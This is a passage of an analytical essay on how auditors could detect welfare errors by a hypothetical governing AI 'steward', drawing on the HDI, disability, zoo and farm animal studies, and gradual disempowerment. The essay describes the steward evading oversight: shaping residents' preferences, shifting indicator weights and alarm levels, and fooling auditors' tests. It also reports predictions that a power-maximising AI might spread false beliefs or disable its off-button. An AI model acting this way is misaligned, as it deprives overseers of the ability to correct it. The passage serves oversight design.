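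Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, criticised these trade-offs when UNDP adopted the multiplying formula in 2010. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated that the index valued a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's recorded income was barely above the minimum that UNDP then used, so its income score was close to zero and a few cents raised it by a large proportion. He pointed out that a poor country whose health care collapsed could still improve its HDI with a little economic growth. By contrast, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he found that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

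Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, reports how Francisco Rodriguez defended the HDI for UNDP. Rodriguez thought it was a mistake to calculate the value of a year of life from the HDI, because the index isn't meant to price anything. He also argued that the new formula was an improvement, because under the old one a country could make up for any loss in one area with a fixed gain in another. Ravallion replied that this second argument is itself about trade-offs, so UNDP can't call them irrelevant. He seems right about that. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that his preferred formula gives less sensible rankings of countries than the HDI, though more sensible trade-offs.

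UNDP's defence is more convincing when people use the index to start a discussion. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares Kuwait with Croatia, which had less than half Kuwait's income per person in the 2019 figures but a life expectancy three years longer. A reader can ask what Kuwait does with its money without deciding how much income a year of life is worth.

An auditor who watched only the HDI would probably miss the error in the province. The average resident over eighty there lost about two years of life. If 60% of people reach eighty, life expectancy at birth fell by about 1.2 years. With life expectancy starting at 80 years and income at $40,000 per person, a 13% rise in income would keep the HDI unchanged, and ordinary growth of just over 1.2% a year would produce that rise within the decade.

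Averages can also hide what happens to the poorest people. The global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress on record outside the pandemic years, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). Yet the number of people in multidimensional poverty also rose, for the first time since 2010, according to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026). Population growth may explain part of that increase.

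The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP could not agree on a single headline number. It calls equal weights, like those in the HDI, "essentially arbitrary", and notes that a list of separate indicators can't show whether a country is better off overall when some rise and others fall. Auditors can investigate a jump in deaths among the over-eighties without knowing whether the country is better off overall, whatever has happened to incomes, so weights matter much less when indicators are used for an audit than when they are used as a target.

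### Disabled people who say their lives are good

Disability is probably the hardest case for judging welfare without relying on people's opinions. Nussbaum's list includes bodily health and the use of the senses, which suggests that a blind person lacks something important. But many disabled people disagree. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), and 54% of those with moderate or serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. An objective-list theorist could explain these answers as adaptive preferences, like the contentment of women who had never had clean water.

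The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that this explanation is circular. To call somebody's satisfaction an adaptation to a bad situation, we must already believe that the situation is bad, which many disabled people deny. Barnes thinks that physical disability makes a person different but not, by itself, worse off. It makes some things harder and others possible, and much of the harm comes from how other people treat disabled people. On her view, disabled people know more than anyone else about what their lives are like, and observers who explain away what they say do them an injustice, much as people once did to gay men and women who said they were happy.

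Richard Lucas, in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), used surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain over time. He found that life satisfaction dropped when people became disabled and recovered little in later years. This counts against the idea that people adapt to anything. It doesn't refute Barnes, because losing a job or facing prejudice could also cause a lasting drop, and people born with a disability never go through the change.

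A steward could use Barnes's argument against the proposed check. It could say that Ada is content with four visits a week, and that auditors who call this adaptation are assuming what they have to prove. But the cases differ in some ways. Many disabled people have lived both with and without their disability, or know people who live without it, while the younger families in the province have never seen eight visits a week. Disabled people have also campaigned for decades for ramps, benefits and jobs, so their satisfaction with their bodies doesn't come from a general habit of accepting whatever they get. More people are also dying in the province, and Barnes doesn't ask anyone to regard that as a mere difference.

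The UN list uses healthy life expectancy, which counts a year with an illness or disability as less than a full year. Suppose it counts a year of life with deafness as 0.8. A treatment that gives a deaf patient ten more years then adds eight healthy years, while one that gives a hearing patient nine more years adds nine. A steward that had to maximise this measure and could treat only one of them would treat the hearing patient. Ordinary life expectancy counts both patients' years equally, so it avoids the dispute over how to weight years lived with a disability.

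Auditors could still investigate a sudden rise in disability without deciding that disabled people are worse off. Barnes accepts that it is usually wrong to cause someone's disability without their consent, partly because the change can be very hard. So if a hospital's delays made 25 people blind, as happened in England, she could condemn the hospital as strongly as Nussbaum would. But if the steward stopped repairing wheelchairs, auditors would learn about it mainly from wheelchair users, not from death counts.

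### Whose idea of a good life should count

Dan Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argue for deferring to people's own views in *Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?* (2015). They argue that governments fail to respect citizens if they promote an official idea of the good life over the citizens' own, even when the official idea is correct. They don't claim that whatever people value must be good for them. They want policy to follow people's settled values, not passing wishes, so a craving for cigarettes would count for little in someone who cares about staying healthy.

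This is a strong argument against giving a steward a list of goods to maximise, but like the charge of paternalism, it is weaker against an audit. An auditor who found that more people had refused treatment for reasons they had long held could close the case. Over several decades, however, a steward could change settled values as well as passing wishes, and deferring to those values would then partly mean deferring to the steward.

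In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova (2016) asks how researchers can study well-being when they disagree about what it is. She calls a causal claim such as "long commutes reduce well-being" a mixed claim, because testing it requires first making a value judgement about what well-being involves. She argues against a traditional view that scientists should leave such judgements to philosophers or voters, because the judgements come up at every stage of the research and scientists often learn things that bear on them. For example, psychologists believe that attachment matters to children because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions.

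She worries that researchers will build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject (imposition), or will make a value judgement without noticing (inattention). The UN list may contain an example of inattention. One of its indicators adds up the years of life that a population loses to early death, but it counts only deaths before the age of 75, so it would miss every extra death among the over-eighties in the province. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP suggests reviewing the age limit as people live longer, but presents this as a technical matter.

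Alexandrova recommends that researchers state their value judgements openly and check whether their results hold on several theories of well-being. If the results don't hold, she thinks the people affected should help choose the measure. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed list of indicators was complete and had the right balance of objective and subjective items. The final list included both kinds. Anyone could reply, so those who did may not have been typical. Alexandrova would prefer deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of the public meets researchers and officials, hears the case for each option and then tries to agree.

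She calls a measure objective if it has survived this kind of open scrutiny, even if it depends on value judgments. "Objective" means something different in "objective indicator", but her sense applies to death counts too, since someone has to decide that deaths matter and whose to count.

### How far the lists agree on a minimum

If every list shared a few items, auditors could start with those. Survival, nutrition and freedom from disease are the obvious candidates.

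| List | Survival | Nutrition | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nussbaum's ten capabilities | A life of normal length | Part of bodily health | Part of bodily health |
| Human Development Index | Life expectancy | Not included | Not included |
| Multidimensional Poverty Index | Deaths of children | Weight and height of people under seventy | Not included |
| OECD framework | Life expectancy | Obesity only | Mainly people's ratings of their own health |
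| UN list | Healthy life expectancy and deaths before 75 | Low birthweight, and through the poverty index | Part of healthy life expectancy |

Only survival appears on all five lists, and they differ in whose survival they count. The poverty index would miss both Ada's weight loss and her death, partly because its designers had to use surveys that concentrate on mothers and children. They didn't think old people were unimportant, and few of the designers who left out nutrition or disease would deny that those matter.

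The agreement among the lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people helped make several of them. Sen helped create the HDI and, with Joseph Stiglitz, led a 2009 commission that inspired the OECD framework. Stiglitz and two former chief statisticians of the OECD are members of the UN group. A better reason for confidence in a measure is that it passes Alexandrova's test of holding up under rival theories of welfare. Survival passes more easily than almost any other measure, because hedonists and informed-desire theorists can accept it too.

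Some economists think a very short list is enough for most purposes. In *The Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy index*, Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021) build a measure from deaths and poverty alone, which they regard as arguably the two main sources of lost well-being. To detect the error in the province, auditors would need only deaths counted by age. They would need more indicators to notice the unfair treatment of Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker who thought low pay for women was normal. The UN list compares women's hourly pay with men's and records time spent on unpaid housework, so auditors using it might detect a steward that tolerated such treatment.

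A longer list of indicators takes more work to collect and produces more false alarms. If the indicators vary independently and each sets off an alarm at two standard deviations, a list of three will produce at least one false alarm in about one year out of fifteen. A list of 31 will do so in about half of all years, and people may stop paying attention. Long lists also depend on data that is published more slowly. In early 2026, the latest figures for healthy life expectancy were from 2021, and those for low birthweight were from 2020.

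### Who revises the list and who acts on an alarm

Whoever controls a list of indicators has a good deal of power over who looks successful, because adding one item can greatly change the result. In 2026 UNDP introduced an index of how well countries look after nature and give people access to it. The least developed countries scored 0.62 on average and the most developed 0.61, although they are at opposite ends of the HDI.

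Under current UN proposals, governments would keep the power to choose the indicators. After receiving more than 160 submissions from governments, researchers and others, the UN circulated a paper in September that leaves political direction of the new measures to member states and technical work to national statistical offices (UN, 2026). The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants another panel of experts to review the indicators regularly, and asks universities and civil society to do their own analysis where governments have conflicts of interest. These arrangements are sensible for human governments, but a governing AI would hold the government's power over the indicators and might also have taught the experts and funded the universities that are supposed to check them.

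A governing AI could influence the weights without changing the data. One method the group discusses sets weights according to what people say matters to them. Suppose health falls by 10% and convenience improves by 10%. If residents give health 70% of the weight and convenience 30%, the overall score falls by 4%. If ten years of the AI's leaflets have shifted those weights to 40% and 60%, the score rises by 2%, even though every measurement is accurate.

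The same can happen to the alarm level. Suppose residents agree to investigate when deaths are 10% above normal. If they adopt this rule in year zero, when 800 deaths are normal, the alarm goes off at 880. If they adopt it in year ten, when 978 deaths seem normal, it goes off at 1,076.

An alarm also helps only if somebody responds to it. The managers of Mid Staffordshire saw a worrying death rate and blamed it on errors in the paperwork. In the province, the auditors would report to politicians whose voters are content, and the steward would probably offer a plausible explanation. Agreeing on a response in advance could reduce the risk that nobody acts. For example, an alarm might automatically restore eight visits a week in half the districts, chosen at random, until an inquiry finished. That would also help to show whether the cuts had caused the deaths. A false alarm would mean paying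 for some home care that the province didn't strictly need.

Fixing the whole list in advance would protect it from shaped preferences, but lists go out of date. Nine countries had average incomes above the HDI's $75,000 ceiling in 2023. If income per person in one of them fell from $110,000 to $75,000, a drop of almost a third, its HDI would not change. According to the UN, Britain changed its indicators because the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed gaps in what they covered, such as unpaid care. If officials had fixed the list in 2019, it would still have those gaps. A fixed list would also bind people to the prejudices of whoever wrote it, as Barnes fears in the case of disability.

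Allowing revision fixes such mistakes but also lets the steward influence the list by shaping residents' preferences. It wouldn't have to falsify anything if residents came to see deaths over eighty as natural and voted to stop counting them.

A compromise would be to protect a short core, such as deaths and malnutrition at every age, and let later generations add to it but not remove anything. Additions could still weaken the core if auditors combined everything into one score. Adding a fourth equally weighted component to the HDI, for instance, would cut the weight of health from a third to a quarter. Giving each indicator its own alarm avoids this but produces more false alarms.

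There might eventually be good reasons to remove something from the core, and that decision should involve people the steward has not governed, if there are any. A deliberative poll could also help. Unlike a satisfaction survey, it would show residents the old figures for visits and deaths before asking what they thought, and many might be shocked. If Baber is right about the women near Mahabubnagar, this information would be enough to bring out what people had preferred all along. The poll would not help if residents already knew exactly what had changed and no longer minded.

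## Thought experiments and animal studies on errors that leave health intact

A steward could keep deaths and malnutrition low at every age and still govern badly. If it took away people's political power or taught them a false account of their own history, they might live as long as before and never complain. Zoos and farms offer some evidence on how healthy an animal can be while living badly, because keepers control nearly everything an animal eats, sees and does, and can breed animals that resist less.

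### Longer lives in captivity

Mammals usually live longer in zoos than in the wild. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared 59 species and defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. Longevity was higher in zoos for 84% of the species. Animals that breed early and die young gained most, since zoos protect them from predators, disease and fights. Long-lived species gained little, and earlier research had found that female elephants lived longer in the wild. Survival can therefore reveal poor care, but only after a delay. The study could use only generations that had nearly died out, so its figures for long-lived species mostly reflect how zoos kept animals decades ago.

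All the carnivores in the study lived longer in zoos, but carnivores are also especially prone to abnormal behaviour there. An inspector who counted only deaths would conclude that captivity suited them. Tidière and colleagues warn against treating their results as an ethical verdict, and ask whether animals experience an enclosure as a restriction or as a refuge, which can't be determined from death rates.

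The wild can also be too low a standard. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* covers four species, including polar bears and bottlenose dolphins. Their life expectancy in zoos is now 1.65 to 3.55 times that in the wild. Before 1990 the two were about the same, except for polar bears, which already lived longer in zoos. An inspector in the 1980s who used wild dolphins as the baseline would have found nothing wrong, yet dolphins in later zoos lived much longer. Similarly, a steward could look good when compared with a badly run neighbour.

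Sometimes survival improves while another measure of health gets worse. Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, found that half of male king penguins in zoos survive to about 20.7 years, compared with 13.5 in the wild. They took blood from 34 wild and 30 zoo males and estimated each bird's biological age from chemical marks on its DNA. The zoo birds seemed between 2.6 and 6.5 years older than wild birds of the same age. Cristofari and colleagues think that plentiful food and little exercise age the birds faster, while vets and the absence of predators keep frail ones alive. All the sampled birds were still living, so the study can't show that those with older-looking DNA die sooner, but it suggests that auditors need more than one measure of health.

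### Growth and survival as proof of welfare

Farmers have a commercial reason to treat healthy growth as proof that an animal is doing well. Ruth Harrison attacked intensive farming in her 1964 book *Animal Machines*, and the British government set up a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell. According to Brooke's *Fifty years of the Five Freedoms* (2015), the committee recommended in its 1965 report that animals should be free to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom themselves and stretch their limbs. An inspector can check most of this by measuring the pen, whether or not the animal ever tries to turn around.

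Brambell (1967), in *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*, rejected the argument that an animal can't be suffering if it keeps growing or producing eggs or milk. He pointed out that active people who have to sit still for months often put on weight, but would not call it a sign of contentment. He also thought it "absolute nonsense" to demand objective proof of suffering before changing anything. He treated health as only part of the evidence. We judge other people's suffering from their words, looks, behaviour and health together, and he wanted farmers to judge animals in much the same way.

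An article on the California Poultry Federation's website quotes the trade editor Terrence O'Keefe, who defends modern chicken breeds on the grounds that record numbers of birds survive and inspectors reject fewer carcasses than ever. These figures are good evidence that fewer birds have fatal diseases. But breeders and farmers profit from survival and growth, so they have tried to improve these figures for decades. British law allows farmers to keep only animals whose breeding is unlikely to harm their health or welfare, but the campaign group Compassion in World Farming (2022) complains that the industry has widely ignored this rule.

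Brambell's distinction between preventing an urge and frustrating it applies closely to preference shaping. If a farmer removes a hen's eggs, the hen never feels the urge to brood. A cockerel in a low cage feels the urge to crow but can't stand upright to do it properly. Brambell expected the hen to be under much less stress than the cockerel. He also wanted breeders to produce more docile birds, and *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that breeding programmes are advancing rapidly.

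The same reasoning implies that stopping people from wanting something is kinder than letting them want it and refusing. This may spare them frustration, but it removes only the harm that comes from the want itself. In the invented province, residents who had never learned to want eight visits still lost weight when they got four.

### Blind chickens

The philosopher Paul Thompson uses the term "blind chickens" for a general strategy of altering farm birds without changing the barns they live in. His slides, *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, define it as using genetics to relieve the birds' stress by dulling their senses, removing their drives or changing their normal behaviour.

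The blind hens' challenge gets its name from a 1985 study in which Ali and Cheng compared ordinary hens with hens that were blind from hatching because of a natural mutation. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) describes the study in detail. The blind hens didn't peck out each other's feathers or eat each other, as crowded hens often do. They also laid more eggs and ate less. By these measures, a farmer could improve hens' welfare by breeding the whole flock to be blind. Most people find this repellent, and the challenge is to explain what is wrong with it if the hens feel better.

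John Webster, an expert on animal welfare, thinks that such breeding violates an animal's telos, or basic nature, and that this matters even without evidence of stress. Sandøe and colleagues reply that there would be no reason to oppose breeding blind hens if blindness made their lives better and no better long-term solution were available. But they point out that blind hens might discourage farmers from looking for better solutions. Feather pecking harms hens, but it is also a sign that something is wrong with their housing. Breeding that stops the pecking removes that sign, much as the steward's leaflets stopped the complaints.

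In practice, blind hens seem to be worse off. Ali and Cheng studied their birds only between 20 and 28 weeks of age. In a later experiment that followed birds from hatching, nearly 30% of the chicks in one blind strain died, compared with 4% of sighted chicks. The blind birds that survived to adulthood spent 8.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21.2% for sighted hens, and they often walked into objects and other birds. In *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011) found that blind chicks weighed less and walked in circles. The blind chicks also seemed less upset by being alone, which might mean that they coped better or that they got less from company.

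Two ordinary indicators, deaths and weight, therefore revealed harm that the 1985 study had missed by starting too late. For a harder, imaginary case, suppose breeders produced a blind hen that ate well, lived long and never bumped into anything. Only an eyesight test would show that she was blind. A hedonist would say that she had lost nothing, while someone whose list of goods included the use of the senses would disagree. If auditors want to protect a human ability that people could live happily without, they have to measure the ability itself.

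### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described the human version in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. You float in a tank while a machine stimulates your brain so that you feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you don't know they are unreal. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them, and to be a certain kind of person.

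The case tests whether anything matters to us apart from how our lives feel from the inside. It keeps the experiences the same and takes away the reality behind them. If you would refuse to enter the tank, you presumably care about more than experience, which counts against hedonism. But your refusal doesn't show which of the other theories of welfare is right. An objective-list theorist can say that the tank lacks friendship, and a desire theorist can say that people want real friends.

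The original case also isn't about health, but it is easy to extend to cover it. If the tank fed its users well and kept them fit until ninety-five, they would score highly on satisfaction surveys, life expectancy and nutrition, but an auditor could still see that they never met anyone.

People who refuse to plug into the experience machine may do so partly because they like the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that their lives so far had been an illusion created by the machine, and many chose to stay in it. People who grew up under a steward would be in the same position, so their wish to keep the life they knew would be weak evidence that it was a good one.

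### Prosperity without power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without a hostile AI seizing power. People now steer the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies and governments need their work. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, governments can raise money without healthy, educated or cooperative citizens, and have less reason to listen to them.

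In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich. Suppose people's income grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%, because AI systems increasingly build and buy things for their own purposes. After thirty years, people earn about 2.4 times as much, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100% to 14%. Life expectancy and schooling could have improved as well.

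In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food. Death rates would show this, but perhaps only after people had lost the means to respond. An indicator of people's power is useful here mainly because it could change decades before an indicator of health does.

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful. Its author expects people to keep owning companies and taxing whatever AI systems earn, so wealth might end up with a small group of people but not with the machines. The author also doubts that AI-made culture could exploit people for long, because those it exploited would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who did well by choosing what was good for them.

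This argument about copying has at least two problems. First, people may copy the wrong lives. Culture influences what people count as doing well, so those whose tastes come from AI-made entertainment may admire the wrong people, and someone can be rich and respected while holding beliefs that are bad for them. Second, copying requires somebody to copy. If AI products made a tenth of people miserable, the rest could notice and avoid those products, but a steward that changed everyone's expectations together would leave no such group. Copying therefore protects better against addiction, which harms some people quickly, than against a slow loss of power that affects everyone and makes nobody ill.

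The post later imagines how things could go wrong. In that scenario, most people come to take warnings as attacks on their status, stop caring what happens in twenty years, and prefer AI systems that play down the danger, while a shrinking minority resists.

### One mistake in an abundant future

In "No Easy Eutopia" (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a future in which a hundred billion people are happy, rich and free to live almost as they like, in peace and on an unspoiled Earth. They argue that even this world could lose most of its potential value through one moral mistake that hardly anyone noticed. People might mistreat digital minds, for instance, or fill the world with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy or growth.

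Their model treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. In one of their examples the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021, because one very low factor makes the whole product low. An auditor who averaged the scores would think things were going well, and one whose list left out the third factor would see nothing below 0.87.

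The conclusion depends on multiplying the factors. If we added them instead, the same future would keep 78% of its value. Multiplying seems right for some combinations, since a long life without any freedom may be worth little. But it is harder to believe that a lack of cultural variety would cancel out almost all the good in billions of happy lives.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare each future with one of the best that people could achieve, and they accept that a future worth less than half as much might still be wonderful. A society could therefore lose most of that potential without being badly governed, and an auditor who demanded a near-perfect future would have to condemn every government in history. The essay also shows that many moral views already regard the present world as a catastrophe. Environmentalists, socialists and religious conservatives would each add different reasons,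 some of which would conflict.

### Which indicators would move

The value errors that matter most here concern the people a steward governs. A steward could also get wrong the moral question of whether animals, digital minds and future people belong in that group.

| Error | Would the usual health and income measures move? | What auditors could add |
|---|---|---|
| Lost political power | Perhaps much later, if people can no longer protect their living standards | People's share of spending; how often they overturn the steward's decisions |
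| False beliefs | Only if the beliefs affect health or income | Tests of facts that auditors can check for themselves |
| Cultural narrowing | No | The variety of languages, faiths and ways of life |
| Mistreated animals | No | Deaths, injuries, space and abnormal behaviour |
| Mistreated digital minds | No | Nothing reliable yet |
| Neglected future generations | Not in time for the people who caused the harm | Groundwater, soil, forests, debt |

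Some official lists include voter turnout, which seems relevant to political power but doesn't measure whether people's votes change anything. Turnout could stay high for years after the steward had begun to ignore the results.

False beliefs are easier to test for. In year ten, auditors could ask families in the province how many weekly visits frail residents used to receive. If most said four, the auditors would know that people had forgotten the earlier standard, however satisfied they were. The auditors would need their own copy of the old records, because if the steward had written both the history books and the records used to check the answers, people could pass the test with false beliefs.

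Counting cultures can miss how far one of them dominates. One common measure of variety is 1/Σp², where p is the share of people who belong to each group. Ten equally popular traditions score 10. If nine-tenths of people follow one tradition and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, all ten still exist but the score falls to about 1.2. Because this measure depends on people's choices, a steward's influence on those choices would show up in the score, which is an advantage here. But auditors couldn't tell from the score alone whether the steward had pushed people towards one tradition or they had come to like it on their own.

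For animals, inspectors could use the measures that farms and zoos already provide. Digital minds are much harder to assess. To count deaths, auditors would first have to decide whether switching off or retraining a program kills anyone. The program's own reports are little help, since a developer can train it to say that it is content. This is the blind chicken problem again, but with a change that is especially easy to make. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the opposite mistake. If digital minds could vote and multiplied quickly, they might soon outvote human beings. Auditors can count digital voters, but they can't tell from the count whether there are too many or too few.

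A steward that neglects the future can improve today's indicators. One that pumped an aquifer dry might provide cheap food and excellent health for fifty years. If it valued each year's welfare 2% less than the previous year's, it would give harm a century away about 13% of the weight of harm today, and harm five centuries away about 1/24,000. Auditors could detect the loss of water early by measuring water levels, and changing what people want would not alter those levels. They would still have to judge whether something else the steward had built, such as a desalination plant, made up for the loss.

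### Measuring what people could do

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have tried to measure human power without asking what people currently want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals that a person could reach if they pursued them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a set of axioms. A person's power, in bits, is

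log₂ ΣC²

where C is the chance that the person would reach a given goal if they tried, with a discount for delay. Someone who can choose between eight goals and be sure of reaching any of them has three bits of power. Squaring C means that a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones.

The freedom to leave shows how this differs from counting what people do. Suppose residents can always stay in the province and might also settle in any of seven others. The table omits the discount for delay.

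| Situation | Chance of settling in each other province, if they tried | Power | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open border, many want to go | 100% | 3 bits | Many |
| Open border, nobody wants to go | 100% | 3 bits | None |
| Open border, but residents no longer have the skills to live elsewhere | 25% | 0.5 bits | None, if nobody wants to go |
| Closed border | 0% | 0 bits | None |

Emigration could be zero in three of these situations, even though they differ greatly. The power measure distinguishes them, and a change in what residents want affects the measure only if it also changes what they can do.

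Preference shaping could still affect the measure through the list of goals, which Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving from language models and general data about what people want. Their rules require every possible state of the world to belong to at least one goal, so the other provinces couldn't disappear from the list. But if people stopped caring about the differences between them, the list might combine all seven into a single goal, "living somewhere else". An open border would then be worth one bit instead of three, so closing it would look like a much smaller loss. Auditors could prevent this by freezing the list before the steward took office.

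The AI also needs a model of how people behave, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking". A steward might calculate that residents could easily move away when only a quarter would succeed. It would be safer for auditors to find out by experiment how many can.

A measure of individual power can also miss a loss of collective power. A single vote almost never changes an election, so abolishing elections would hardly reduce any one resident's chance of reaching a goal. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could calculate the power of groups pursuing shared goals, which would reveal the loss, but they base their main measure on individuals.

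They designed the measure as a goal for AI systems to pursue, not as a tool for audits. In a small simulated world, a robot that knew nothing about a person's actual goal fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five training runs. But their analysis also predicts that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals, disable a button that would destroy it, or gain even more power for itself than it gave to people. A steward trained to increase human power might therefore spread the kind of false beliefs that auditors would want to catch.

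The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that how much people use AI is a poor measure of how much power they have lost. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have more control over what they build, or less. The post also warns against counting options that people don't understand. For example, a remote control for the universe would be of little use if its buttons were unlabelled.

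The post's most practical suggestion is to send human overseers decisions they ought to reject and see whether they do. If officials in the province caught 80 of 100 planted mistakes in year zero and only 30 in year ten, they would probably be approving the steward's decisions without much thought. The planted mistakes should be sums that don't add up or clear breaches of the law, because an official who had come to think that four visits were plenty might sincerely approve a plan for three. One commenter adds that institutions can fail even after somebody notices a problem, because they respond slowly or fear liability.

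### Freedoms that nobody wants to use

A steward could most easily influence measures of how often people use their freedoms, such as turnout, emigration, complaints or the number of new political parties. It could also influence surveys of whether people feel powerful. If any of these figures fell, auditors would not know whether people had lost the freedom or lost interest in it.

Auditors could separate the two by paying a random sample of residents to try to move away, start a newspaper, or get one of the steward's decisions reversed. The share who succeeded would not depend on how many residents wanted to do these things. It would also reveal lost skills, provided the auditors chose ordinary residents and not trained lawyers. But the steward might recognise the testers and help them. Even if fifty testers could leave without trouble, the system might still stop fifty thousand people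 from leaving.

An unused freedom is less clearly worth protecting. Nussbaum would protect it, since she wants people to have capabilities whether or not they use them. On a simple desire theory, losing an option that nobody wants harms nobody. A desire theorist could still value the option as insurance, because people may change their minds or have children who want something different.

The power to remove the steward protects residents only if they eventually use it. Suppose residents could vote the steward out at any election, the count was honest, and everyone who tested the process succeeded. Auditors would find the residents' power undiminished. But if the steward had also taught residents never to want a different government, it could keep making the same mistake indefinitely.
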